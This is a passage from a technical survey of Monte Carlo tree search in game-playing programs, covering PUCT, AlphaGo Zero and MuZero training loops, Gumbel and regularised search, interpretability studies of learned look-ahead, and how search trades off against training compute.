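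AlphaGo played better with priors from the policy network that imitated people than with priors from the stronger copy improved by self-play. This is presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the improved copy concentrated on a single best one. A prior has to keep good moves in the search, which can then choose among them.

Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A version spread over many machines beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none on the full board, without the head start that MoGo had needed.

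### The PUCT rule

Inside the tree, AlphaGo and its successors choose moves by PUCT. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, trace it to a bandit rule by Christopher Rosin whose name stands for "predictor plus UCB". In its usual form, the program takes the action

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\left[Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\right].$$

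$Q(s,a)$ is the mean evaluation of the simulations that took action $a$ from state $s$, like the mean payoff in UCB1. $P(s,a)$ is the prior. $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has taken $a$ from $s$, and the sum under the root is the total number of visits to all actions at the node. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the bonus.

UCB1 gives equal bonuses to moves with equal visits. PUCT multiplies the bonus by the prior, so an untried move with a prior of 0.5 gets fifty times the bonus of an untried move with a prior of 0.01. The bonus also falls faster with visits, as $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$. Because the denominator is $1+N$, an untried move has a finite score, so PUCT can leave most moves untried. UCB1 must try every move once before it can compare them, which in Go would take about 250 simulations at every node.

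If the prior is wrong, however, the search can take a long time to try the best move. Suppose a network gives a prior of 99 per cent to a move worth 0.6 and 1 per cent to a move worth 1, with $c=1$ and a $Q$ of zero for untried moves. The first move's score soon settles near 0.6. The second move's score is $0.01\sqrt N$, so the search doesn't try it until it has simulated the first move about 3,800 times. If the second move's prior were exactly zero, the search would never try it, however many simulations it ran.

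### The loop from search back to network

DeepMind (2017) announced a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that learned from its own games alone, starting from random play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list three further changes. The network's input was only the stones on the board, without hand-made features. One network with two outputs, $(p,v)=f_\theta(s)$, replaced the separate policy and value networks. The search used no rollouts, so $v$ alone evaluated each new node.

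The training loop works as follows. In every position of a game against itself, the program runs a search guided by the current network. The search turns its visit counts at the root into probabilities,

$$\pi_a\propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau},$$

and the program draws its move from them. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the most-visited move dominates. Visit counts of 60, 30 and 10 give probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at $\tau=1$, and of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $\tau=0.5$. When the game ends, the program stores each position with its search probabilities $\pi$ and the winner $z$. Training then changes the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

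$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+k\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities $p$ equal those of the search. The third keeps the parameters small, which helps prevent overfitting. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which produce better targets.

This is distillation, because the loop trains an amortised policy to give immediately the answer that a direct search took many simulations to find. The game with the counters shows why repeating the loop helps. Once the network has learned that a player facing three counters loses, a search from five needs to look only one move ahead. When it has also learned that four and five are won, a one-move search from six finds that both moves lose. With each round, the learned values spread from the end of the game towards the start, as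 in backward induction. Here, though, a network rather than a table stores the values, and it has to generalise to positions it has never seen.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, with 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. After 36 hours it was stronger than the AlphaGo version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. Much of the gain came from the network's design. In tests on a fixed set of games, switching to a newer type of network with shortcut connections between its layers added about 600 Elo points, as did combining policy and value in one network.

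To see what self-play contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. The human-trained network predicted professional moves better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. However, the self-taught program learned "ladders", long forced chases across the board, only late in its training, although human beginners learn them early.

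AlphaZero extended the method from Go to chess and shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) observed in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the best chess programs depended on human effort specific to chess. AlphaZero instead used the same algorithm and network design for all three games and was given only their rules.

MuZero searches without being given the rules, using three learned functions instead. The first turns the current observation into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third gives the policy and value for any hidden state. The search runs as before but moves through hidden states instead of board positions. The functions are trained only to predict rewards, values and policies accurately, so the hidden states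 need not correspond to pictures or boards. Learning a model made the method usable on Atari video games, where the program has no simulator, but errors in the model can mislead the search.

| Program | Source of training | Evaluation of a new node | Model used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | human games, then self-play | value network and rollout | rules of Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | self-play | network value only | rules of Go |
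| AlphaZero | self-play | network value only | rules of chess, shogi or Go |
| MuZero | self-play, or play in the environment | network value only | learned |

MuZero Reanalyze, a variant of MuZero, revisits stored games and repeats the searches with the newest network. It uses the new search policies as targets, in place of the old ones, in 80 per cent of training updates, according to *NPFL139, Lecture 12*, course material from ÚFAL, an institute at Charles University in Prague.

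### What the visit counts maximise

The PUCT formula came from experiment, and for several years nobody could say what the resulting visit counts were optimal for. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found an answer. Write $p$ for the prior, $q$ for the current estimates of the actions' values, $N$ for the total number of visits and $|A|$ for the number of actions. Define the share of visits that action $a$ has received, and a multiplier, as

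$$\hat\pi(a)=\frac{1+N(a)}{|A|+N},\qquad \lambda_N=\frac{c\sqrt N}{|A|+N}.$$

The extra visit per action only prevents division by zero. With these definitions, the PUCT score of an action is exactly

$$q_a+\lambda_N\frac{p_a}{\hat\pi(a)}.$$

Grill and colleagues show that the visit shares track the policy $\bar\pi$ that solves

$$\bar\pi=\arg\max_{y}\;\Big[\,q\cdot y-\lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}[p,y]\,\Big],$$

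where $y$ ranges over all ways of dividing probability among the actions. The product $q\cdot y$ is the average value of an action drawn from $y$. On its own it would put all the probability on the action with the highest estimate. The divergence penalises policies that differ from the prior, and $\lambda_N$ sets the weight of that penalty. For large $N$, $\lambda_N$ falls roughly as $1/\sqrt N$.

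To find the maximum, set the derivative with respect to each $y_a$ equal to a common constant $\alpha$, which is there because the probabilities must add up to one:

$$q_a+\lambda_N\frac{p_a}{y_a}=\alpha,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar\pi(a)=\frac{\lambda_N\,p_a}{\alpha-q_a}.$$

The left-hand equation contains the PUCT score, with $y_a$ in place of the visit share. All actions therefore have the same score at the optimum, as Frankston and Howard (2026) point out in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*. The search moves towards this optimum because it always visits the action with the highest score and each visit lowers that score, so the scores gradually level out. Grill and colleagues prove that the chosen action's visit share is never greater than its share under $\bar\pi$. If $\bar\pi$ stayed constant during the search, each action's visit share would end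 up at most $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$ away from its share under $\bar\pi$.

Two moves are enough to see the size of the effect. Let the prior be 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, and hold the value estimates at 0.5 and 0.6, so that the network prefers the worse move. With $\lambda=0.1$ the condition that the probabilities add up to one is

$$\frac{0.09}{\alpha-0.5}+\frac{0.01}{\alpha-0.6}=1.$$

Its solution is $\alpha\approx0.632$, and the better move gets $0.01/0.0316$, or about 32 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for smaller $\lambda$, with $c=1$.

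| Simulations | $\lambda$ | Share of the worse move | Share of the better move | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (prior only) | – | 90% | 10% | 0.510 |
| about 100 | 0.1 | 68% | 32% | 0.532 |
| about 10,000 | 0.01 | 9% | 91% | 0.591 |
| about 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1% | 99% | 0.599 |

A search of this kind begins at the learned policy and moves towards the maximiser as its budget grows. At 100 simulations it is still closer to the learned policy, and a program that plays its most-visited move would pick the worse one. The two moves have equal shares of the visits at about 250 simulations. Even after a million, the worse move receives nearly one visit in a hundred, because its share falls only as $1/\sqrt N$. For given value estimates, the balance between following the learned policy and maximising therefore depends on the budget, the prior and $c$.

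The calculation holds $q$ fixed, whereas a real search keeps revising it. In the limit, the visit shares concentrate on the action with the highest *estimated* value, but the calculation does not establish that the estimates become correct. Grill and colleagues show that plain UCT also tracks the solution of a similar problem, with a uniform prior, a different measure of divergence, and a penalty that again weakens at about $1/\sqrt N$.

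The same arithmetic shows how many simulations the training loop can save. Suppose the network learns the shares from each 100-simulation search exactly, and these become the prior for the next search, with the same value estimates. At $\lambda=0.1$ and a value difference of 0.1, each round replaces the better move's share with its square root, taking it from 0.10 to 0.32, 0.56, 0.75, 0.87 and 0.93. Five rounds of 100 simulations raise the share slightly more than one search of 10,000 does. Real networks learn their targets only approximately, and repeated rounds would amplify errors in $q$ in the same way.

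### Searching well with few simulations

If the visit counts only approximate $\bar\pi$, a program can compute $\bar\pi$ directly from the estimates it already has. Grill and colleagues expected this to help most at small simulation budgets. With five simulations, each move's share of visits can only be a multiple of one fifth, and if the search finds an excellent move on its last simulation, the counts hardly reflect it. Actions the search never visited also get no improvement in the training target.

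"Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization" modifies a scaled-down MuZero to use $\bar\pi$ for acting, for selecting moves in the tree and as the training target. On the Atari game Ms Pacman, which has at most 18 actions, the modified version scored much higher with 5 simulations per move. From about 24 simulations the scores were similar, though the modified version was still slightly better with 50. Most of the gain came from the better training target with 5 simulations, and from selection inside the tree with 50, probably because nodes deep in the tree have few visits even when the total budget is large.

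Danihelka and colleagues found a worse problem, in which search makes a program weaker than its network alone. For example, suppose three actions have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true values of 0, 0 and 1. Sampling an action from the network's priors gives an average value of 0.2. A program that uses its only two simulations to try the two most probable actions, then picks the better one, gets 0. Training on such results would teach the network to avoid the only good action.

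Their remedy adds randomness in a way that guarantees no loss on average, provided the search evaluates the actions it visits correctly. The program draws one random number $g(a)$ for each action from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail to the right. It adds $g(a)$ to the logarithm of the prior and simulates the $n$ actions with the highest sums. This amounts to drawing $n$ different actions according to the prior. Afterwards, it takes from these the action with the highest

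$$g(a)+\log p(a)+\sigma(q(a)),$$

where $\sigma$ is any increasing function. Without the last term, the program would simply be drawing one action from the prior. Adding it can change the choice only to an action with an equal or higher value. In the example, two draws include the good action 49 per cent of the time, and if $\sigma$ gives the values enough weight, the average reward rises from 0.2 to nearly 0.49.

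With more simulations, the program has to decide how often to try each sampled action. Only the final choice counts at the root, as Coulom had noted, so Danihelka and colleagues replace PUCT there with *sequential halving*. With 200 simulations and 16 sampled actions, the program divides about 50 simulations evenly among all 16, drops the worse half, divides another 50 among the remaining 8, and continues until one is left.

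The training target also changes. The program gives every unvisited action the policy's average value, so that being unvisited counts neither for nor against it, and then raises or lowers each action's prior according to its value. On 9×9 Go, the ordinary MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, whereas the Gumbel version learned reliably with 2. Both used 800 simulations per move in the final tests, so this result concerns learning from small searches and is little evidence of how well either version plays with them. On the full board, where both trained with 400 simulations, the Gumbel version was at least as good.

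#### Work from 2026

Frankston and Howard apply $\bar\pi$ at every node and use it to avoid building the tree step by step. In their algorithm, RMCTS, a node that receives $N$ simulations uses one to get the network's prior and value, then divides the other $N-1$ among its actions in proportion to the prior. The nodes below repeat this process with the simulations they receive. The algorithm then passes values up from the bottom of the tree, averaging the values of each node's actions with the weights $\bar\pi$.

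They illustrate it with a small one-player game. Going left ends the game with a reward of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, between rewards of −3 and 2. The average of those two rewards is −0.5, so equal sampling prefers left, the same mistake it made in the A/B game. RMCTS also samples the two options equally, 250 times each, but $\bar\pi$ gives 99.6 per cent of the weight to the reward of 2. Going right is therefore worth about 1.98, and the root policy chooses it with probability 98.4 per cent. UCT would send later simulations to the better option, whereas RMCTS keeps the equal split and corrects the weights.

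RMCTS is faster than ordinary tree search because it can send all positions at the same depth to the graphics processor together, while ordinary tree search must usually wait for one evaluation before it can select the next position. For one position in Othello with 1,024 simulations, the time fell from 390 to 8.9 milliseconds. But RMCTS plays slightly worse per simulation, because it cannot shift simulations to moves that start to look good. Over 64 Othello games, it lost by an average of 4.0 discs when both methods used 256 simulations. With 512 simulations against 256, it won by 7.2 discs and still took less than a tenth of the time. The tests covered three fairly small games, with one small network for each.

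Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, address a different weakness. The Gumbel programs increase the weight of the value estimates as the most-visited action gathers visits, and they apply that one weight to every action at the node. An action with two visits then moves the policy as strongly as one with two hundred. Oren and colleagues give each action its own weight:

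$$\pi'(a)\propto\pi(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_a^2}\cdot\frac{\hat A(a)}{\beta}\right).$$

$\hat A(a)$ is the estimated advantage of action $a$, or how much better it is than the policy's average, and $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of that estimate. The constant $\tau^2$ describes how much true advantages vary, and $\beta$ controls how close the new policy stays to the old one. The fraction is 1 when the estimate is perfect. When $\sigma_a^2$ equals $\tau^2$, the fraction is one half, so the estimate counts half as much. In tree search, $\sigma_a^2$ is roughly inversely proportional to the action's visit count.

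In 9×9 Go, this rule was 108 Elo points stronger than the Gumbel version of AlphaZero, averaged over five training runs. Adding a network output that predicts each action's value increased the lead to 277 points, although the same output made the original program weaker. Under the standard Elo formula, these leads correspond to winning about 65 and 83 per cent of games. The search rule is optimal for an objective that assumes unbiased, normally distributed errors, and Oren and colleagues acknowledge that other assumptions would lead to other rules. A value network that consistently overrates a type of position violates the assumption of unbiased errors, and more visits to such positions would only give the mistake more weight.

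### How strong the networks are alone

A program can also skip the search and either play the network's most probable move or draw a move from its probabilities. The AlphaGo team used the second method with the policy network improved by self-play. The network won 85 per cent of games against Pachi, a good open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, while its raw network, playing without search, had a rating of 3,055. If the Elo formula held over a gap of 2,130 points, the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The raw network was still almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144 and searched with 176 graphics processors. Distillation had therefore given a single network evaluation roughly the playing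 strength of an entire earlier search program.

Search adds less in some domains than in others. On Atari, *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's results by acting directly from its policy network, without search. It learns a model only as an extra training task that improves the network.

Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, took amortisation further in chess. They used Stockfish 16, a leading search program, to produce about 15 billion scores for the legal moves in positions from 10 million games. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 270 million parameters to predict these scores. It plays the legal move with the highest predicted score. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, but its rating against other programs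 was only around 2,300. The transformer receives only the current position as input, so it cannot detect when a move would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw.

All of the transformer's training scores came from a search program, so its strength is evidence of how much a network can learn from search, not that search was unnecessary. The transformer is also close to the boundary between the two kinds of optimisation, because it compares moves at decision time but scores each one with a learned prediction, without working out what follows from the move.

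### Looking ahead inside a network

A network may reach such strength by recognising patterns, or it may have learned to do something like look-ahead. Researchers have examined the internals of networks to find out which.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built to reproduce AlphaZero's results in chess. The network is a transformer that has separate activations, or internal values, for each of the 64 squares. The team ran three kinds of test on tactical puzzles with one clearly best line of play.

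In the first test, the researchers made a small change to a position so that the best move no longer worked, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activations of a single square from the changed run into the original run and measured how much less the network favoured the right move. The drop was unusually large for the square where the player's *next* move would land, two turns later. In the second test, they found components that carry information between the squares of later moves and those of earlier ones, and disabling these components made the network's choice worse. In the third, they trained a *probe*, a small model that reads the network's activations, to predict the player's best move two turns ahead, and it did so with 92 per cent accuracy.

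The probe alone would be weak evidence, because information can be present in a network without affecting its output. The first two tests are stronger evidence because they involved changing the activations and observing the effect. But a single line dominates in these puzzles, so the results may not apply to quiet positions. The results also show only that the network represents how a good line continues, not that it searches by comparing several lines and keeping the best.

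A network trained to play Sokoban gives a clearer case. In this puzzle the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck for good, so solving it takes planning. The network is recurrent, meaning it can repeat its internal computation several times before each move. It learned from rewards alone, without a model or a search algorithm. Earlier work had found that it solves more puzzles when given extra computing steps before its first move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that in difficult positions it sometimes walks in circles, which gives it extra computing steps. They could predict its later actions with probes that read its activations, and control those actions by editing the same activations.

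Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, traced how such a plan forms. They used probes to read, for each square of the board, the direction in which the network plans to move or push a box. Over successive steps of computation, the network extends partial routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and replaces routes that do not work. This resembles a search in both directions at once. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activations, the network followed it. The evidence comes from small networks in one type of puzzle, where a plan is a path on the board, so it is easy to read.

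These findings qualify Millidge's expectation that a fixed number of steps makes powerful search difficult inside a network. Leela's policy network does some look-ahead in a single pass, though the look-ahead Jenner and colleagues found is short and follows one line of play. The Sokoban network goes further, and unlike Leela's, it runs repeated steps. A system without a search algorithm in its code may therefore still do part of its optimising at decision time.

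Such a network still lacks the flexibility that the searching player had when the rules of the counters game changed. Leela's policy network does a fixed amount of computation per position. Whatever it uses to tell good lines from bad came from training, so changing that generally means retraining the network.

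## How breadth, depth and time limit the search

A search program, unlike a policy network, can spend more computation on a hard position than on an easy one. How much this helps depends mainly on how fast the tree grows and how much of it the program can skip.

### The size of a full tree

A game with $b$ moves per position and $D$ moves in all has $b^D$ possible sequences, which the AlphaGo team put at about $35^{80}$, or $10^{123}$, for chess and $250^{150}$, or $10^{360}$, for Go. The whole tree, counted level by level from the root, has

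$$1+b+b^2+\dots+b^D=\frac{b^{D+1}-1}{b-1}$$

nodes. At a branching factor of 35, as in chess, 97 per cent of them are on the last level, so looking one move further costs far more than everything before it.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, give the breadth and depth of two smaller games. Connect Four offers at most 7 moves per turn, and games between their programs lasted 25.4 moves on average. In Pentago a player places a piece and then rotates a quarter of the board, which allows up to 288 moves per turn, and games lasted 16.8 moves on average. If every turn offered the maximum number of moves, games of these lengths would have about $3\times10^{21}$ possible sequences in Connect Four and $2\times10^{41}$ in Pentago, so Pentago has by far the larger tree even though its games are shorter.

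By the same formula, a full search of $N$ final positions reaches a depth of $\log N/\log b$ moves, counting each player's turn as one move. A million positions cover 3.9 moves in chess and 2.5 in Go. Searching ten times as many positions adds 0.65 of a move in chess and 0.42 in Go. If an action is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, $b$ is infinite and a full search cannot finish even the first level.

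### Alpha-beta pruning

In a two-player game, a program can skip much of the tree without changing the result. In the A/B game with an opponent, evaluating b1 shows that the opponent can hold the first player to 0 after B. A is worth 0.6, so B cannot beat it, and the program does not need to evaluate b2.

Alpha-beta pruning applies this reasoning throughout the tree. The program keeps two bounds: alpha, the score the player is already sure of, and beta, the score the opponent can already limit the player to. It stops examining a position once that position's value can no longer fall between them.

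The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. To establish that a position is worth exactly $v$, it must first show that the player can get at least $v$. This takes one good move at each of the player's turns and every possible reply at the opponent's. If $D$ is even, these lines of play have $b^{D/2}$ final positions. The program must also show that the opponent can prevent anything better, which takes another $b^{D/2}$. One final position belongs to both sets, so the minimum is

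$$2b^{D/2}-1.$$

With perfect move ordering, a four-move search in chess examines 2,449 final positions instead of 1.5 million. The exponent falls from $D$ to $D/2$, so the program can look about twice as far ahead in the same time. The worst ordering saves nothing. Chess programs therefore usually run a shallow search first and use its results to order the moves for a deeper one.

Pruning does not stop the exponential growth. Even with the exponent halved, a full game of chess leaves about $10^{62}$ final positions to search. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, timed an alpha-beta solver on Connect Four positions, which it can solve exactly. They ranked the positions by how often they came up in play. The most frequent ones, which tend to come early in the game and have large trees below them, took exponentially longer to solve than the rare ones.

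### UCT on random game trees

UCT does not prune, but its selection rule gives poor moves few simulations. Kocsis and Szepesvári compared the two methods on artificial games. Each move by the first player has a hidden random value between 0 and 127, and each move by the second player has one between −127 and 0. The sum of these values at the end of the game decides the winner. They used trees with two moves per position and twenty levels, and trees with eight moves per position and eight levels. They averaged the results over 200 trees, with 200 runs on each.

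On both kinds of tree, UCT needed about as many simulations to stop choosing wrong moves as alpha-beta needed to examine final positions. UCT could be faster than alpha-beta if a small error rate was acceptable. With equal sampling, the error rate levelled off while still substantial, for the same reason as in the original A/B game.

Kocsis and Szepesvári then varied the depth $D$ from 4 to 20 with two moves per position, and the number of moves $b$ from 2 to 8 at depth eight. The number of simulations UCT needed grew roughly as $b^{D/2}$, like alpha-beta with good move ordering. For two moves and twenty levels, $b^{D/2}$ is 1,024, while the full tree has over a million final positions. The actual number of simulations also includes a constant factor.

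These trees suit a sampling method because two games that share most of their moves have similar totals, so the result of one helps predict the other. The experiment also used an exploration bonus that was adapted to deterministic games and shrinks faster at deeper nodes. UCT can need vastly more simulations in trees designed so that the best line is surrounded by bad ones.

### How far ahead to look when rewards are discounted

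Many planning problems have no final move. A common solution is to discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward now counts in full, the same reward one step later counts 0.9, and two steps later 0.81. If no reward is larger than $R$, everything after the first $H$ steps adds up to at most

$$\gamma^H R+\gamma^{H+1}R+\dots=\frac{\gamma^H R}{1-\gamma}.$$

A planner that can tolerate an error of $\varepsilon$ may ignore these rewards once the sum is no larger than $\varepsilon$, which requires

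$$H\ge\frac{\log\big(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/R\big)}{\log\gamma}.$$

For $R=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the right-hand side is 43.7, so the planner must look 44 steps ahead. With only two actions per step, there are $2^{44}$ paths, or about 18 trillion. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 lengthens the horizon to 688 steps.

### Sparse sampling

Random outcomes make the tree even broader. If an action can lead to a thousand states, a full tree needs a branch for each. In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) prove that a planner can do without most of these branches. Their algorithm needs only a simulator that returns a reward and a random next state for any state and action.

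The algorithm has the same recursive structure as the later method of adaptive multi-stage sampling, but it uses no bandit rule. It draws the same number of next states, $C$, for each of the $k$ actions at a state. At depth $H$ it sets the value to zero, then works back up the tree, averaging over the samples and taking the maximum over the actions:

$$\hat V_h(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\hat V_{h-1}(s_i)\Big].$$

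The running time is of order $(kC)^H$, which again does not depend on the number of states, and that number may be infinite. The algorithm only needs the average value of the states that might follow, and a small sample can estimate this well even though it represents the full range of those states poorly.

The number of simulator calls needed for the guarantee still grows exponentially with the horizon, and the constants are enormous. In the example with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem requires a depth of 101 instead of 44, because the planner makes a small error at every decision and these losses add up. With two actions, it also requires about $8.6\times10^{12}$ samples per action at every node, so the whole search would take around $10^{1337}$ simulator calls. Nobody would run the algorithm with these settings, but the theorem matters because the number of calls doesn't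 depend on the number of states.

Kearns and colleagues suggest drawing fewer samples far from the root, where rewards count for less. Taking $\gamma^{2i}C$ samples at depth $i$ reduces the running time to about its square root with little extra error. They also suggest merging nodes at the same depth that represent the same state. If only $N_0$ states are reachable, each level then has at most $N_0$ nodes, just as a few labels were enough for the game with the counters.

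However, Kearns and colleagues prove that for some problems, any planner with only a simulator needs a number of calls that grows exponentially with depth. They consider a tree with two actions per state and depth $H$, in which only one final state, chosen at random, gives a reward. A simulation that misses the reward rules out only the final state it reached, so the planner needs on the order of $2^H$ calls. Monte Carlo tree search can do much better only if early results, or a network trained on similar problems, indicate where the good moves are.

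### What happens where the search stops

Most searches stop long before the end of the game and use an evaluator to estimate the value of what remains. With discounting, if the evaluator is wrong by at most $e$ at depth $H$, the error at the root is at most $\gamma^H e$. In the earlier example, the true value of a state can be as high as 10, so a planner that estimates every value as zero can be wrong by 10 and must look 44 steps ahead. With an evaluator that is never wrong by more than 0.5, 16 steps are enough, and the number of paths falls from 18 trillion to 65,536.

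Chess and Go have no discounting, so an error at the cut-off can reach the root at full size. Suppose a chess program stops its search just after its queen has taken a pawn. An evaluator that only adds up pieces counts this as a gain of one pawn, although the opponent's next move captures the queen. Searching one move further reveals the recapture, but the same error, called the *horizon effect*, can then occur at the new cut-off.

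The effect can also make a program delay a loss instead of preventing it. If the opponent is about to win a bishop, the program may give up a pawn to force a reply, and then another pawn, until the loss of the bishop lies beyond the cut-off. The search then scores the bishop as saved. Chess programs reduce the problem by searching further wherever captures are still possible, so that they evaluate only quiet positions.

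Monte Carlo tree search has no single cut-off depth, because the tree grows deeper below some moves than below others. Baier and Winands point out in *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids* that rollouts to the end of the game can often detect long-term consequences. But because the tree is selective, the search is more likely than a full-width search to miss a single strong reply and fall into a trap.

Averaging adds to this risk. Suppose an opponent has thirty replies, one that wins at once and 29 that lose. After one simulation of each reply, the player's average is 29 wins in 30, although the position is lost. The average falls only as later simulations concentrate on the winning reply.

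### How much programs search per move

The number of simulations a program can run depends on the time available and the speed of its evaluator. MoGo's rollouts were fast enough to run hundreds of thousands per move. Programs guided by networks run far fewer, because their evaluation of each new node is much better but slower. Research projects that train many programs keep the number especially low. Examples include the work of Neumann and Gros, the MuZero experiments in Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, and the AlphaZero programs for the board game Hex in Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*.

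| Program and use | Year of publication | Search per move |
|---|---|---|
| MoGo, games with ten minutes of thinking time | 2011 | about 300,000 simulations in the opening, 20,000 in the endgame |
| AlphaGo Zero, self-play training | 2017 | 1,600 simulations |
| AlphaZero, chess match against Stockfish | 2017 | one minute, at about 80,000 positions per second |
| MuZero, tests by Hamrick and colleagues | 2020 | 10 in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 50 in other Atari and control tasks, 150 in 9×9 Go |
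| AlphaZero for Hex, by Jones | 2021 | 64 nodes |
| Gumbel MuZero, final tests in 9×9 Go | 2022 | 800 simulations |
| AlphaZero for four board games, by Neumann and Gros | 2024 | 300 simulations |

AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations are too few to complete the second level of a full tree in Go. If the prior leaves about three serious moves per position, they cover a tree between six and seven moves deep. For a language model, the limit on search is usually a number of tokens.

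### What extra search buys

In the 2017 AlphaZero paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues measured how the playing strength of AlphaZero and Stockfish in chess changed with thinking time. Stockfish searched about 70 million positions per second, nearly 900 times as many as AlphaZero, but AlphaZero's rating rose faster as both programs got more time per move. They took this as evidence against the common belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for chess. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the search method, because AlphaZero also had a much stronger evaluator and ran on different hardware.

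Extra time often brings smaller and smaller gains. Against GNU Go, Crazy Stone gained the equivalent of about 60 Elo points from the first doubling of its time and 30 from the second.

Jones used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, to measure how search trades off against training. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and rated the snapshots by playing them against each other. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards of up to 9×9, so he could set perfect play at a rating of zero.

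On the 9×9 board, he varied the size of the search tree from 1 to 512 nodes per move. For any one snapshot, strength rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. Comparing snapshots of equal strength, he found that ten times as much computation in training replaced about fifteen times as much in search, and this held until the search was down to a single node. For a network of the same size, ten times as much training would therefore reduce the search needed from 512 nodes per move to about 34.

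Jones had expected search to need so much less compute than training that one could not easily replace the other. His explanation is that search has to optimise for only one position, whereas training has to optimise for every position the network may encounter. This explains why searching for a single move takes so little compute, but it does not predict the figure of fifteen.

The exchange rate also shows when amortisation saves compute overall. Let $T$ be the compute used for training and $S$ the total compute used for search over all the moves the program will ever play. Training ten times as long uses an extra $9T$ and saves $\tfrac{14}{15}S$, so it reduces the total if $S$ is more than about 9.6 times $T$. Longer training is therefore a better use of compute than more search for a program that will play millions of games, but not for one that will play only a few.

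The rate may differ in other games. Jones found that a program with twice the training computation of its opponent wins about two thirds of the time. Neumann and Gros calculate from his data that playing strength grows as training computation to the power 1.3, which would mean winning 71 per cent of games. They measured an exponent of only 0.55 in Connect Four and Pentago, which would mean winning 59 per cent with twice the computation. They do not know the reason, but suggest it may be the type of game or the design of the network.

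#### When deep search helps

Hamrick and colleagues tested which uses of search make MuZero strong on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and 9×9 Go. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the full program gets 100. A version that looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets, and never searched to choose an action, had a median score of 46.7. The median was 68.5 with deep search only for the training targets, and 66.7 with search only for choosing actions during training. Using search for both raised it to 90.3, although this version acted without search in the final tests.

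Most of the benefit therefore came from search during training, when a network can learn from the results. Search during the final tests made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the program swings up a two-part pendulum.

Deep trees were often unnecessary even for training. Limiting the tree to two levels still gave reasonable results in Sokoban and Go. Greater depth helped in those two tasks, in Acrobot and in Ms Pacman, but hurt in Minipacman, a small version of the same game. In a separate test, the program used PUCT only at the root and, below it, sampled moves from the policy network. This made no measurable difference except in Go.

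The team also ran trained programs with more simulations than they had used in training. With the normal budget, the programs scored 7.4 points more than with no search, but with 625 simulations they scored 4.7 points less than with the normal budget. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned model may build up along longer paths. They did not run this test in Go, but they note that the original MuZero paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), found that more simulations helped in that game.

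One experiment tested the model's role by replacing it with the exact simulator. Results improved, but the median gain over the normal budget was only about 2 points. Ms Pacman's score more than doubled, though the simulator also revealed information the player cannot normally see, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again.

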